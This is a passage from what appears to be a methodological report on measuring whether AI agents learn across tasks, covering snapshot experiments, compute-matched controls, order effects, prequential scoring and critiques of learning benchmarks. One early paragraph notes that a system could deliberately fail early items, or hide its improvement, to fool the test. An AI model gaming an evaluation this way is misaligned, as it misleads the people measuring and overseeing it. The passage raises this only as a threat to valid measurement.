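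The remaining aid is to assume that ability drifts only gradually between sessions, so a sharp rise during an hour of testing is probably within-session learning. This assumption suits a child's development better than software updates, which can change ability abruptly. Truong and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's estimated ability on a safety benchmark rose across three versions from January to June 2023, then fell by 0.97 with the November version. A smooth curve through the first three points would not have predicted the fall.

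*Measuring growth in students' proficiency in MOOCs* (2019) applied a similar division to three online courses, with one component for growth across the whole course and another for growth within each learning objective. Both of its models fitted better than the ordinary Rasch model and predicted students' answers with an average accuracy of 76%. This supports the view that proficiency grew, but it does not show that the growth is divided correctly between the components, because different divisions can predict the same answers. Truong and colleagues say there is still no formal account of when L and S can be separated.

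The framework also assumes that the subject does not optimize against the test. A system that deliberately failed early items and then answered normally would look like a fast learner. One that improved but hid its improvement would look as if it were not learning. Randomizing the order of the items would not expose either strategy, because the system could follow it in any order. A developer who tunes a system to the test also violates the assumption.

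### Running copies from one snapshot

An evaluator can turn learning back on and give the same test in 50 different orders to 50 copies of one snapshot, as long as the copies share no memory. A school can't do this with a child, who can take a test for the first time only once. If the evaluator controls the servers and the saved state is identical at the end of one session and the start of the next, there is no drift between sessions. On a hosted service, the nearest substitute is a set of new accounts with empty memories, all tested within a short period, though the provider could still update the model during the test.

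The number of runs depends mainly on the length of the test. If every copy gains λ per item, and its answers are otherwise independent, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√(12 / (m × n³ × p(1 − p)))

where m is the number of runs, n is the number of items in each, and p is a typical chance of success. For 100 items and p(1 − p) of about 0.24, one run gives a standard error of 0.007, which is too large to detect a gain of 0.01 reliably. Fifty runs reduce it to 0.001. Estimating the item difficulties from the same runs costs about one extra run.

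Even after 50 runs, the 95% interval for λ would extend from about 0.008 to 0.012. For a learner known to start at 40%, that interval corresponds to an ability of 60% to 69% after 100 items. With 50 items per run instead of 100, the same precision would take 400 runs, or 20,000 answers instead of 5,000. Long runs are more efficient because more learning accumulates, but only if the gain stays constant throughout.

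The evaluator needs more runs than the formula gives, because real copies do not all learn equally well. A good or bad note early in a run can affect dozens of later answers, so those answers are not independent. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) built agents' memories from the same tasks in different orders, froze each final memory, and tested it on the same programming problems. For two existing memory methods, the results depended noticeably on the order. The evaluator should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the differences between whole runs.

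*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that, for a learning agent on ALFWorld, scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points from task order and 1.1 from randomness in the model's output. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(1.8² + 1.1²), or about 2.1 points. To estimate the average score to within 1 point with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 18 runs, each with a new order. Running one order 18 times would average out the randomness in the output but would not reduce the 1.8-point variation from order.

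These standard deviations come from a comparison with only five seeds (settings that determine the random choices in a run), and an estimate from so few runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the true variation were twice as large, the evaluator would need four times as many runs. A pilot with ten or more orders would help the evaluator choose the final number more reliably. Each new order requires running the whole sequence again, as Dong and colleagues note, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

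## Separating starting ability from learning by experiment

An evaluator who can save and restore a system can test copies of one saved state under different conditions, called *arms* as in a clinical trial. Differences between the arms show how much of a score comes from each of starting ability, extra computation and learning, so the evaluator does not have to infer learning from the order of the system's answers.

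### The procedure

1. Save a snapshot of the whole system before it has met any item. Every arm starts from this snapshot.
2. Split the items into two matched sets, A and B. Pair up items of the same kind and similar difficulty, then toss a coin to decide which of each pair goes into A. Keep near-duplicates in the same set, or an answer remembered from A will look like skill on B.
3. Decide what feedback the learning system gets after each answer. It should match what users will provide.
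4. Run the arms. One copy takes set A with a reset before every item. Another does the same with as many attempts and as much computation as the learner uses. A third learns its way through A. The evaluator then takes a snapshot of the learner and tests it, with learning off, on B and again on A.
5. Go back to the original snapshot, swap A and B, and repeat.

The resets have to be complete. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for running agents with memory off. Each run gets a new session and a new temporary workspace. Runs may share login credentials, but no history, cache or memory directory. If the software cannot disable general memory, the run gets an empty memory of its own. Evaluators collect files and logs afterward but write nothing back.

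How tasks are split between learning and testing determines what kind of transfer an experiment measures. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes repeating the same task or a near-duplicate, solving a new variant from the same family, and applying a shared structure to a different task. *PlugMem* (2026) tests the second kind. It groups web tasks by template, uses one task from each template for learning, and tests on the rest. To test whether learning transfers to new templates, an evaluator would put all tasks from each template in either the learning set or the test set. *PlugMem* also adds human demonstrations to the agent's memory before the final test, so the gain it reports there reflects both the agent's own learning and human teaching.

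Gains may also fade once the system has done something else. *SEA-Eval* (2026) has the system attempt a task, then three unrelated tasks, then either the original task or a variant of it. The same filler tasks could go between the learning run and the final tests in step 4.

### A worked example with 200 items per set

Suppose an agent normally makes one attempt at each item. When it is learning, it makes three attempts, submits the answer it rates best, finds out whether that answer was right, and updates its notes.

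| Arm | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reset before every item | A | 40% |
| Reset before every item, with the learner's attempts and computation | A | 46% |
| Learning through the set | A | 55% |
| Snapshot taken after A, learning off | B | 58% |
| Same snapshot, learning off | A again | 75% |

The snapshot also gets three attempts and the learner's computation on each item, so its scores are comparable with the 46%.

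Extra computation adds 46 − 40 = 6 points, because neither of those copies carried anything from one item to the next. The transferable gain is 58 − 46 = 12 points, since both copies had the same budget and neither had seen the items it was answering. The item-specific gain is 75 − 58 = 17 points. Together, these make up the 35-point gain an evaluator would report from running set A before and after. Only 12 of those points would help a user who brings new tasks and already allows three attempts.

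The learning run's score of 55% is an average over the whole test. If ability had risen steadily from 46% to 58%, the average would have been about 52%. The higher score might mean the agent learned most of what it could early on, but a 3-point difference is too small to tell.

Swapping the sets protects the result if one set is harder than the other. Suppose B is 4 points harder than A. The snapshot would then score 54% on B, and the transferable gain would appear to be 54 − 46 = 8 points. After the swap, a copy that learned on B would score 58% on A, compared with 42% for a reset copy on B, for an apparent gain of 16 points. The average of the two gains is again 12 points.

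For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 points for most of these arms. The standard error of the difference between scores on two separate sets of items is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2 to 22 points for the transferable gain and from about 7 to 27 for the item-specific gain. The estimate for extra computation is more precise because both arms answer the same items. If the extra attempts turned 20 wrong answers into right ones and 8 right answers into wrong ones, the net gain would be 12 items, or 6 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

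*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that learned from earlier tasks with an agent that did not. The learning agents wrote memories during 100 tasks and then attempted 50 new ones with the memory frozen. They solved 47 to 49 of the new tasks, while the agent without memory solved 39. One of the memory agents averaged 9.5 steps per task, compared with 21.0 without memory, so extra steps do not explain its advantage. The published uncertainty intervals account for the choice of tasks, but not for how much the results might change if the learning phase were repeated.

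### One learning run is one observation

The standard errors above assume independent answers, which is reasonable when the evaluator resets the system before every item. But the answers in a learning run share a history, and the snapshot carries that history into all 200 items of set B.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one event can affect later tasks in a run. The agents used websites and kept notes. When a map site did not load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points along the surface of a sphere. The estimate occasionally passed, so the agent added the method to its notes. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the formula on later tasks. Another run from the same starting state might never have produced that note.

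Researchers ran two memory methods three times each on 12 groups of web tasks. In 17 of the 24 combinations of method and task group, scores varied more between runs than they did for the same agent without memory. On 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with a method called ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but they are enough to show that a single run could easily mislead.

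Adding test items does not solve this. Suppose that snapshots from repeated learning runs differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 6 points. If one snapshot's score on 200 items is used to estimate what the learning method usually achieves, the standard error is √(3.5² + 6²), or about 7 points. Testing that snapshot on 2,000 items would reduce the error only to about 6 points. Averaging the scores from ten learning runs, each tested on 200 items, would reduce it to 4 points or less.

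The evaluator should repeat the whole procedure from the original snapshot, calculate the gain for each run, and treat each gain as one data point. If five runs give transferable gains of 15, 4, 18, 9 and 14 points, the mean is 12 and the 95% interval is about 5 to 19. Pooling the 1,000 answers in each arm as if they were independent would give an interval of 8 to 16, which is too narrow.

Each run also needs its own item order. Ye and colleagues found that ReasoningBank beat the agent without memory by 1.5 points on one benchmark when the tasks were in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, but did worse than that agent by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. Shuffling can also help. In *Speculate with Memory*, one memory system's accuracy on household tasks was 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped together and 42.4% when the order was random.

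In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) had GPT-4o-mini choose maneuvers while merging onto a highway in a driving simulator. Each memory method learned from eight practice episodes. Jia and Li then froze the memory and tested the agent on 100 new episodes. With the first practice set, two methods avoided a collision in 67% and 66% of tests, compared with 51% without memory. When Jia and Li repeated the learning with nine other sets of eight episodes, the two methods scored between 8% and 48%, below the agent without memory every time. Over all ten sets, memory lowered the score by an average of about 20 points. Testing the memories from the first set on more episodes would have measured their success more precisely, but it would not have shown that the other nine sets gave worse results.

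Even five runs that agree can be misleading. Jia and Li also distilled each set of practice episodes into a short list of rules. The agent avoided collisions 97% to 98% of the time with rules from the first five sets, but 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23% of the time with rules from the next five. These results show how much a conclusion can depend on which experiences a system happened to learn from. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model and the simulator is simple, so the results don't show that memory harms current agents.

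### Giving the control as many attempts

Retrying raises scores even when an agent learns nothing. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. An agent that gets four attempts and a notebook will beat one that gets a single attempt, even if it never uses the notebook. The proper comparison is with an agent that has the same budget but carries nothing from one attempt to the next. Most tests of this control involve repeated attempts at one task, but the reasoning also applies to learning across tasks.

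In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) allowed an AI agent up to four attempts at each of 87 command-line tasks. After a failure, a second agent read the record of the attempt and revised the first agent's memory.

| Condition | Attempts allowed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 1 | 30 |
| With initial memory | 1 | 28 |
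| With initial memory, never revised | 4 | 51 |
| With memory revised after each failure | 4 | 53 |

The learning agent solved two more tasks than the control in the third row. Without that control, learning would seem to have added 23 solved tasks. The two four-attempt conditions shared the same first attempt, so luck at that stage could not favor either. The learning agent solved seven tasks that the control missed and missed five that the control solved, which is about what chance would produce (p = 0.77).

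Counting tasks solved within four attempts is a poor way to detect learning, because an agent can solve more tasks just by retrying. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured the success rate per attempt. On the 56 tasks for which the agent had learned something, this rate rose from 17.4% to 21.9%, a gain of 4.5 points with an interval from −0.9 to 9.8. On one task they examined closely, the agent succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts with the initial memory and 15 of 16 with the revised one. The memory may well help on a few tasks, but the experiment is too small to establish an average effect.

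The same system did much better when tasks had something in common. Yu and colleagues built memories from failures on 16 customer-service tasks, froze them, and tested them on 86 other tasks with the same tools and policies. Eight of nine versions beat the initial memory, by 9 to 17 points. The ninth, which the software never retrieved during the test, showed no clear gain.

Memory can also do worse than retrying without it. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared three existing memory methods with memory-free retries, allowing six attempts per task. No method beat memory-free retries in all six combinations of three models and two sets of computer tasks. One of the methods, Reflexion, has the agent write a reflection after each failure. It raised the success rate on shopping tasks from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

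A reflection that misdiagnoses the failure can keep an agent pursuing the wrong approach, while an agent that starts fresh might try something else. In one shopping task, the agent with reflections failed all six times, while the one without them looked at a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. On a set of household tasks, the agent solved 15 only with reflections and 13 only with plain retries. Bai and colleagues' own method beat plain retries in all six settings, though the interval included zero in two of them. Two of the three existing methods they tested, including Dynamic Cheatsheet, were built to carry notes between tasks, not between attempts at one task, so their verdict on the existing methods needs some care.

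The evidence from software repair is less decisive. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a plain retry fixed 29.8% of 181 failed repairs. The rate was 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher with various forms of memory, but the data are consistent with either a modest gain from memory or none.

Sometimes memory clearly improves performance beyond what a second attempt alone does. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that a second attempt without memory raised three models' success on long tasks by 2.0 to 2.7 points, while a second attempt with helpful memory raised it by 19.7 to 31.2. The larger gains come from a condition designed to make memory helpful, so they do not show how often an agent's own notes would help.

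A matched control doesn't help if every arm fails. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restored a puzzle to the same state and let agents retry it under three memory conditions. All 24 retries in each condition failed, so the experiment could not rank the conditions. A short pilot would show whether the items are hard enough to leave room for improvement and easy enough for some copies to succeed.

### Controlling for what notes do to the prompt

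Adding notes gives a system more information, but it also makes the prompt longer and can change how the system behaves overall, for example by making it more cautious. Jia and Li tested this by giving an agent irrelevant text of the same length as one memory method's notes. The agent avoided collisions in 80% of tests, compared with 66% when it used that method's best memory. With one sentence advising it to drive defensively, the agent avoided collisions in 98% of tests. A script that always slowed down also reached 98%.

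Collision avoidance was a bad measure of what the agent had learned, because the agent could score well just by driving slowly. Jia and Li also calculated how often the agent avoided a collision, finished in time and kept up a reasonable speed. The distilled rules that had scored 97% to 98% on collision avoidance scored zero on this combined measure.

Another control replaces the right notes with notes from elsewhere. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares memory cards matched to the task with shuffled cards and with no memory. For two of its models, Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, matched cards were hardly better than no memory. If matched cards beat shuffled ones in such a case, it may be because irrelevant cards hurt performance. An evaluator who uses filler or shuffled notes should therefore also keep the arm with no notes.

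A more direct check is to test each frozen snapshot twice on the same episodes, once with its stored notes and once with access to them turned off, as Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. If the score stays the same, the notes do not explain why the system does better than its baseline. This check suits only systems that learn by saving information to a store.

### When a memory effect is probably an artifact

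Son, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a question-answering system that stores its reasoning and looks up similar reasoning later. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, they argue that when a benchmark's questions are independent, an apparent effect of memory is more likely to be an artifact than real.

They argue that a correct experiment on such benchmarks should find roughly no effect. Each question comes with its own evidence, so nothing learned from one question is meant to help with the next. The only stored reasoning likely to help is reasoning about the same question from an earlier run, and a fair experiment has to delete that before each arm starts. The remaining reasoning comes from unrelated questions, so an experimenter who finds a large effect should look for a mistake.

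Their own corrected experiment fits this. On eight benchmarks with about 100 questions each, memory changed accuracy by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 4.6. In the six benchmarks they examined first, the system could have found stored reasoning for only 24% of the questions. The estimated effect on questions with stored reasoning to find was −1.2 points, but the interval ran from −7.3 to 4.6, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether the memory would help when it has something useful to retrieve.

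The argument is convincing when a system can't learn anything from one question that helps with another. But items that are scored separately can still share a method, as in the Game of 24, where GPT-4o's large gain was real. Before the test, an evaluator should write down what the system could learn from an early item that would help with a later one. If there is nothing, a gain is a reason to inspect the experiment.

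Son and colleagues found four such problems in their own earlier work.

The system stored reasoning in its memory, but no other part of it ever read that reasoning. Both arms of every earlier experiment had therefore run without memory, and any difference between them had some other cause. Software often hides this kind of failure by continuing to run without the missing component. Experimenters can catch it by counting how often the system retrieves something from memory and rejecting the run if the count is zero.

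Repeated runs were not independent, because a repeated run could look up answers that earlier runs had left in the store. In one run, the store already held reasoning for all 100 questions. On one benchmark, scores rose with every repeat in all six groups of otherwise identical runs, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 10,000. Clearing the store lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228.

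**The arms differed in more than memory.** On one multiple-choice benchmark, memory seemed to add 37 points, but the researchers had fixed the code that reads the chosen letter in only one arm. With the same code in both arms, the difference was 1 point. The arm with memory had also always run first. Comparing the full requests that the two arms send to the model would reveal differences in setup, but only alternating the arms protects against changes over time.

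Identical runs varied with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a single score was uncertain by 9 or 10 points in either direction, which is more than the differences between systems that Son and colleagues had been ready to report. Their earlier estimate, made by resampling the questions within one run, was only half the true uncertainty. When they later cleared the store between repeats, the standard deviation fell below 1 point, which suggests that contamination had caused much of the variation.

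Failed runs can also create an apparent effect. In the corrected experiment, 23 questions failed without memory and 7 failed with it, mostly because the software stopped before answering. Counting these failures as wrong answers gives the 1.5-point gain, and excluding them reduces it to 0.3 points. On a combined benchmark that was excluded from the average, a server outage during the arm without memory produced an apparent gain of 7.1 points.

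Leaving out failures can bias the comparison. In the software-repair experiment, retries with the full history of the first attempt hit the input limit 11 times, compared with 6 for plain retries. Dropping those retries raised the apparent benefit of the history to 13.3 points because it removed more failures from the history arm. A failure caused by the memory should count against it, but if an outage caused the failure, that item should be rerun in both arms.

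### Symptoms and their likely causes

Many of these problems leave a recognizable pattern in the results.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The gain disappears on new items | The system remembered particular answers | Report it as item-specific; search the notes for item text |
| The gain disappears when the control gets the same budget | Extra attempts or computation | Report success per attempt as well |
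| The gain appears in only one order or one learning run | A favorable sequence or a lucky note | Add runs, each with a new order |
| Irrelevant text of the same length helps as much | A longer prompt or a change in general behavior | Check whether a trivial strategy also scores well |
| The gain remains with the notes turned off | Another difference between the arms | Compare the full requests sent to the model |
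| Identical runs score higher each time | A store that survived the reset | Search the store for test questions before each run |
| Memory makes no difference and the log shows no retrievals | The memory never reached the model | Fix the connection and rerun |
| One arm has many more failed runs | An outage, or a limit that one arm reaches sooner | Find the cause before deciding how to score them |
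| Every arm scores near 0% or 100% | Items that are too hard or too easy | Choose new items with a pilot |
| The baseline scores far below its published result | A faulty copy of the baseline | Reproduce the published result first |

Jia and Li ran into the last problem in their own tests. A faulty version of a competing memory method avoided collisions in only 37.5% of tests, which made their own method look much better. After they repaired it, it avoided collisions in 67%, and the two methods' results were indistinguishable.

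## Scoring a system on how well it learns

A controlled experiment can show how much one system learned. A benchmark that ranks systems by how well they learn must also reduce each run, with its early failures and later successes, to a single score. Different scoring methods can rank the same systems differently.

### Scoring each item before the system learns from it

Many tests of learning agents use some form of *prequential* scoring, which the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984 as a way to judge forecasts and the models behind them. The word blends "sequential" with "predictive" or "probability", according to *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021). In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid traces the approach to earlier work on calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time).

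A weather forecaster who works this way states the chance of rain tomorrow, waits to see the weather, takes a penalty for any error and only then revises the model. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives two rules that distinguish this from cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training. The forecaster never uses the future to predict the past, and predicts each outcome exactly once. The best model is the one with the smallest total penalty. Dawid's approach works with any measure of error, as *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) points out, so an evaluator of agents can count right answers.

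The agent answers item i using only what it has kept from items 1 to i − 1. The evaluator marks the answer, and the agent may then see feedback and update its notes or weights. If s(i) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the running average after t items is

R(t) = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(t)] / t

If no item repeats, the expected value of R(t) is the test average, one of the four target quantities defined earlier. The majority-vote training described earlier breaks the prequential rule because the model trains on every question before receiving its final score on them.

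R(t) also depends on how hard the items are. Evaluators can remove that dependence by running a copy of the system without memory through the same sequence and averaging the item-by-item differences between the two.

### What a running average hides

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving each of the first three items. It then finds a method that raises its chance to 80%, but at item 9 a bad note lowers it to 60%.

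| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (%) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Expected running average (%) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 57.8 |

The running average keeps rising from item 5 to item 8, although the system has stopped improving. It also rises at item 9, when the system gets worse, because 60% is still above the earlier average. A reader who mistook the second row for a learning curve would see slow, steady progress, when the system actually improved in one jump and later got worse.

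In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same simulated household tasks in five rounds. With the safeguards against unhelpful notes switched off, its success rate fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. Its average over all five rounds was 76.4%, 8.5 points higher than its success rate in the final round.

Repeating tasks also changes what the average means. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving any task it hasn't yet solved, stores each solution that works, and copies it when the task returns. Over five rounds of the same tasks, its expected success rates are 40%, 64%, 78%, 87% and 92%, an average of 72%. On new tasks it would still succeed 40% of the time. The evaluator scores each attempt before the agent can learn from it, but from the second round on, the agent may already have learned from an earlier attempt at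 the same task. The five-round average therefore includes item-specific gain, which a single pass through new tasks would exclude.

### Four summaries of a learning curve

Suppose an evaluator takes snapshots of two systems after every 20 items and tests them on fresh items. System A starts at 50%, reaches 70% after 20 items and stays there. System B starts at 20% and improves steadily to 80% after 100 items. If scores change linearly between snapshots, which system ranks higher depends on which of the common summaries the evaluator uses.

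| Summary | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the stream | 68% | 50% | A |
| Slope of a fitted straight line | 0.14 points per item | 0.60 points per item | B |
| Final level on fresh items | 70% | 80% | B |
| Items needed to reach 60% | 10 | 67 | A |
| Items needed to reach 75% | Never reached | 92 | B |

Because the average combines starting ability with learning, a system frozen at 70% would beat both of these.

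The slope is the easiest measure of learning to misread, although it looks like the most direct. System A gained a full point per item over its first 20 items, which is faster than B ever learned, but a straight line fitted to the whole curve spreads that gain over 100 items. B also had more room to improve, and a slope is hard to interpret without the starting level.

The number of items a system needs to reach a set standard measures how quickly it learns, which its final level does not. The system that scores best can depend on the standard, as it does here. Some systems never reach the standard, so the evaluator should also report how many runs did. The standard should be a success rate over several items, because one right answer may be luck.

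### Benchmarks that give the system new items

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people at Twenty Questions. The player asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a word from a list of 157, and scores more for finding it sooner. The models also played Who is Undercover, a party game in which players give clues to work out who has a different secret word.

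Each of the three models, all now old, wrote a short strategy based on five rounds of play and was then tested on 32 cases. One baseline had no strategy, and another had a strategy that the model wrote from the rules alone. The second baseline helps separate the value of experience from the effect of having any strategy in the prompt. The table gives the scores for Twenty Questions and the win rates for Who is Undercover.

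| Game and model | No strategy | From rules alone | From experience | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, GPT-4o | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.271 |
| Twenty Questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.264 | 0.137 | 0.281 | 0.262 |
| Twenty Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.203 | 0.275 | 0.276 |
| Undercover, GPT-4o | 0.156 | 0.063 | 0.172 | 0.188 |
| Undercover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.344 |
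| Undercover, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.281 | 0.406 |

Experience raised all six scores slightly. In Who is Undercover, the gains were at most one extra win in 32 games. Claude won twice as often with the strategy it wrote from the rules alone as with the one it wrote from experience. On a third test, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, experience lowered two models' scores and left Claude's unchanged.

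In a longer run of 50 rounds of Twenty Questions, Wang and colleagues plotted running averages with and without experience. Claude's lead over its baseline without experience was clearest in the first five rounds and later narrowed, which they interpret as diminishing returns from extra experience. The narrowing suggests something worse than diminishing returns, because the gap between the running averages would have stayed the same if experience had kept giving Claude the same advantage in every round. Its advantage in later rounds must have been smaller than its earlier average.

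Eight students also played 20 rounds, and all of them finished with a higher running average than Claude. Wang and colleagues conclude that people learn faster. The students did improve noticeably, and some of that improvement came after a single game, but a higher running average can also come from a better start. Researchers can't reset a person to measure a no-experience baseline, so the comparison of learning speeds is weaker than the comparison of scores.

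*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges 648 problems into 182 sequences of seven related problems, such as sliding puzzles with different grids and symbols. Before each problem, the model sees the earlier ones in the sequence, its own solutions and detailed feedback from a grader. As a baseline, the model solves each problem alone. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54.3% alone and DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.7%. In sequence, o3-mini rose to 64.8% and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 46.4%, a gap of 18 points. Five of the nine models did better in sequence overall, one of them by only 0.1 points, but seven did worse on summarization.

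Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest slope, 2.08 points per problem. With 182 sequences, the standard error of that slope is about 0.7 points even if all the answers are independent, so small differences between models' slopes could easily be due to chance. Subtracting the baseline score at each position would remove the effect of any difference in difficulty between early and late problems. Dou and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning tended to have steeper slopes, and suggested this was because those models started lower and had easier gains available.

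Another *EvaLearn* measure is the average position of the first correct answer, which counts as 8 if the model solves none of the seven problems. o3-mini averaged 1.57. A frozen system with a 64.8% chance of solving each problem would average about 1.54, so this measure gives almost no evidence about whether o3-mini learned.

The choice of baseline matters even more in Evo-Memory, the benchmark of task sequences from Wei and colleagues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their ReMem agent, which reasons about its stored experience and discards what seems unhelpful, completed an average of 78% of tasks across four interactive benchmarks. The plain baseline without memory completed 24%, but ReAct, an agent that reasons between actions and keeps no store of past tasks, completed 57%. ReMem's gain is 54 points over the plain baseline and 21 points over ReAct.

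ReMem helped less on separate questions, where Claude's average rose from 0.54 to 0.58. Its advantage over an agent that simply received its history correlated with how similar a benchmark's tasks were to one another (0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude).

Wei and colleagues also ran two of the interactive benchmarks in both orders of difficulty. ReMem averaged 77% from easy to hard and 81% from hard to easy. ExpRAG, a simpler agent that looks up similar past tasks, averaged 57% and 69%, so the gap between them was 20 points in the first order and 12 in the second. In the caption of one figure, they warn that its running averages over fixed sequences are "not learning curves", and the same caution applies to any such plot without a matched baseline.

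### Benchmarks that teach first or repeat tasks

MemoryAgentBench, introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025), gives an agent a long text in chunks to memorize and asks questions only at the end. In the part on learning, the text contains labeled examples, such as customers' banking requests sorted into 77 categories, and the agent then classifies other sentences. Another task provides thousands of turns of conversation about movies and asks for recommendations. The result is closer to a final level on fresh items than to a prequential score, because the agent answers nothing while it studies.

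GPT-4o-mini classified 82.0% of the sentences correctly when it kept as much of the text as would fit in its context, but only 32.4% when it used Mem0, a memory product that stores extracted information. This is good evidence that the way a text is stored can destroy most of what an agent could have learned from it. But the main results include no agent that skipped the study phase, so they do not show how much any agent learned. A model may classify many requests correctly without examples if the category names describe them, though not if the labels are arbitrary codes.

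StepLearn, built by Zhao and colleagues, uses prequential testing inside the agent. After an informative step, it writes a rule with a predicted effect, for example that clicking the account link will open the customer's account page. The agent may use the rule immediately in the current task, but the rule can't guide other tasks until StepLearn has checked its predictions against what happens in later ones. StepLearn sets each prediction before the agent acts. To pass, a rule needs support from at least two later episodes and from at least 67% of the episodes with a clear result.

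Zhao and colleagues gave agents 134 household tasks and 155 web tasks five times each and averaged the results of all attempts. The table shows success rates with GPT-5-mini, including those of EvoTest, the strongest competing method.

| Agent | Household tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No learning between tasks | 21.6% | 46.5% |
| EvoTest, first round | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| EvoTest, all five rounds | 71.3% | 55.6% |
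| StepLearn, first round | 85.1% | 58.7% |
| StepLearn, all five rounds | 84.0% | 59.9% |

StepLearn already led EvoTest in the first round, when every task was new, so its advantage here did not come from repetition. With another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, StepLearn's score on web tasks rose from 54.8% in the first round to 61.9% in the last. That improvement may carry over to new tasks or apply only to the repeated ones. The study included no new tasks at the end, so we can't tell which.

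The gap of more than 60 points between StepLearn and the agent without learning is harder to interpret. Removing step-by-step learning lowered the household score by 2.4 points, removing immediate use of new rules lowered it by 2.2, and removing the safeguards on stored rules lowered it by 7.6. None of these tests removes all the stored knowledge while leaving the rest of StepLearn's agent unchanged, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from learning.

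The benchmarks differ most in how they handle fresh items and order.

| Benchmark | Fresh items | Varied order | No-memory baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, test cases after five rounds of play | No | Yes, and a rules-only strategy |
| *EvaLearn* | New problems within each sequence, but no separate final test | Not in the main results | Yes |
| MemoryAgentBench | Yes, questions after the study phase | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
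| Evo-Memory | New tasks throughout, but no separate final test | Two orders, on two benchmarks | Yes |
| StepLearn | In the first round only | No | Yes |

### When recall passes for learning

An agent can improve with experience just by looking up old cases. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, April 2026) compares such an agent to someone who writes lessons in a diary and benefits from them only after finding the right page. The paper contrasts this with internalized learning, a lasting change in the model itself, for example in its weights.

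Their main argument concerns new combinations of familiar ideas. Suppose a field has 20 concepts and each task combines two of them, which gives 190 possible pairs. An agent has stored worked examples of n pairs and gets those right. On any other pair, the frozen model is right with probability at most α, even with stored examples in its context. Its overall accuracy is then at most

n/190 + (1 − n/190) × α

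If α is 50%, the agent needs 152 stored pairs to reach 90%. With 40 concepts there are 780 pairs, and the agent must store 624 of them. A system that learns the rule for combining concepts may need far fewer examples, because the number it needs depends on the complexity of the rule, not on how many pairs exist.

The argument depends on α staying below the target. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the limit disappears if the model can work out the rule from examples in its context. They also accept that a stored rule or program can generalize, as GPT-4o's program for the Game of 24 did, so using knowledge kept outside the weights is not always recall.

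To test for the difference, Xu and colleagues propose teaching an agent concepts one at a time over many sessions, then testing it on combinations it has not seen. The evaluator would compare systems that store episodes, store rules, update the model or combine these methods, giving each the same experience and computation. Each system would take the test with and without access to what it had stored. Xu and colleagues have not run a compute-matched experiment of this kind on frontier models.

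The test without stored material is the notes-off check described earlier. It is useful if the system's weights have changed, but it adds little if they are frozen, because the system then returns to its starting ability without its notes. For a product that will always have its notes, performance on new combinations matters more.

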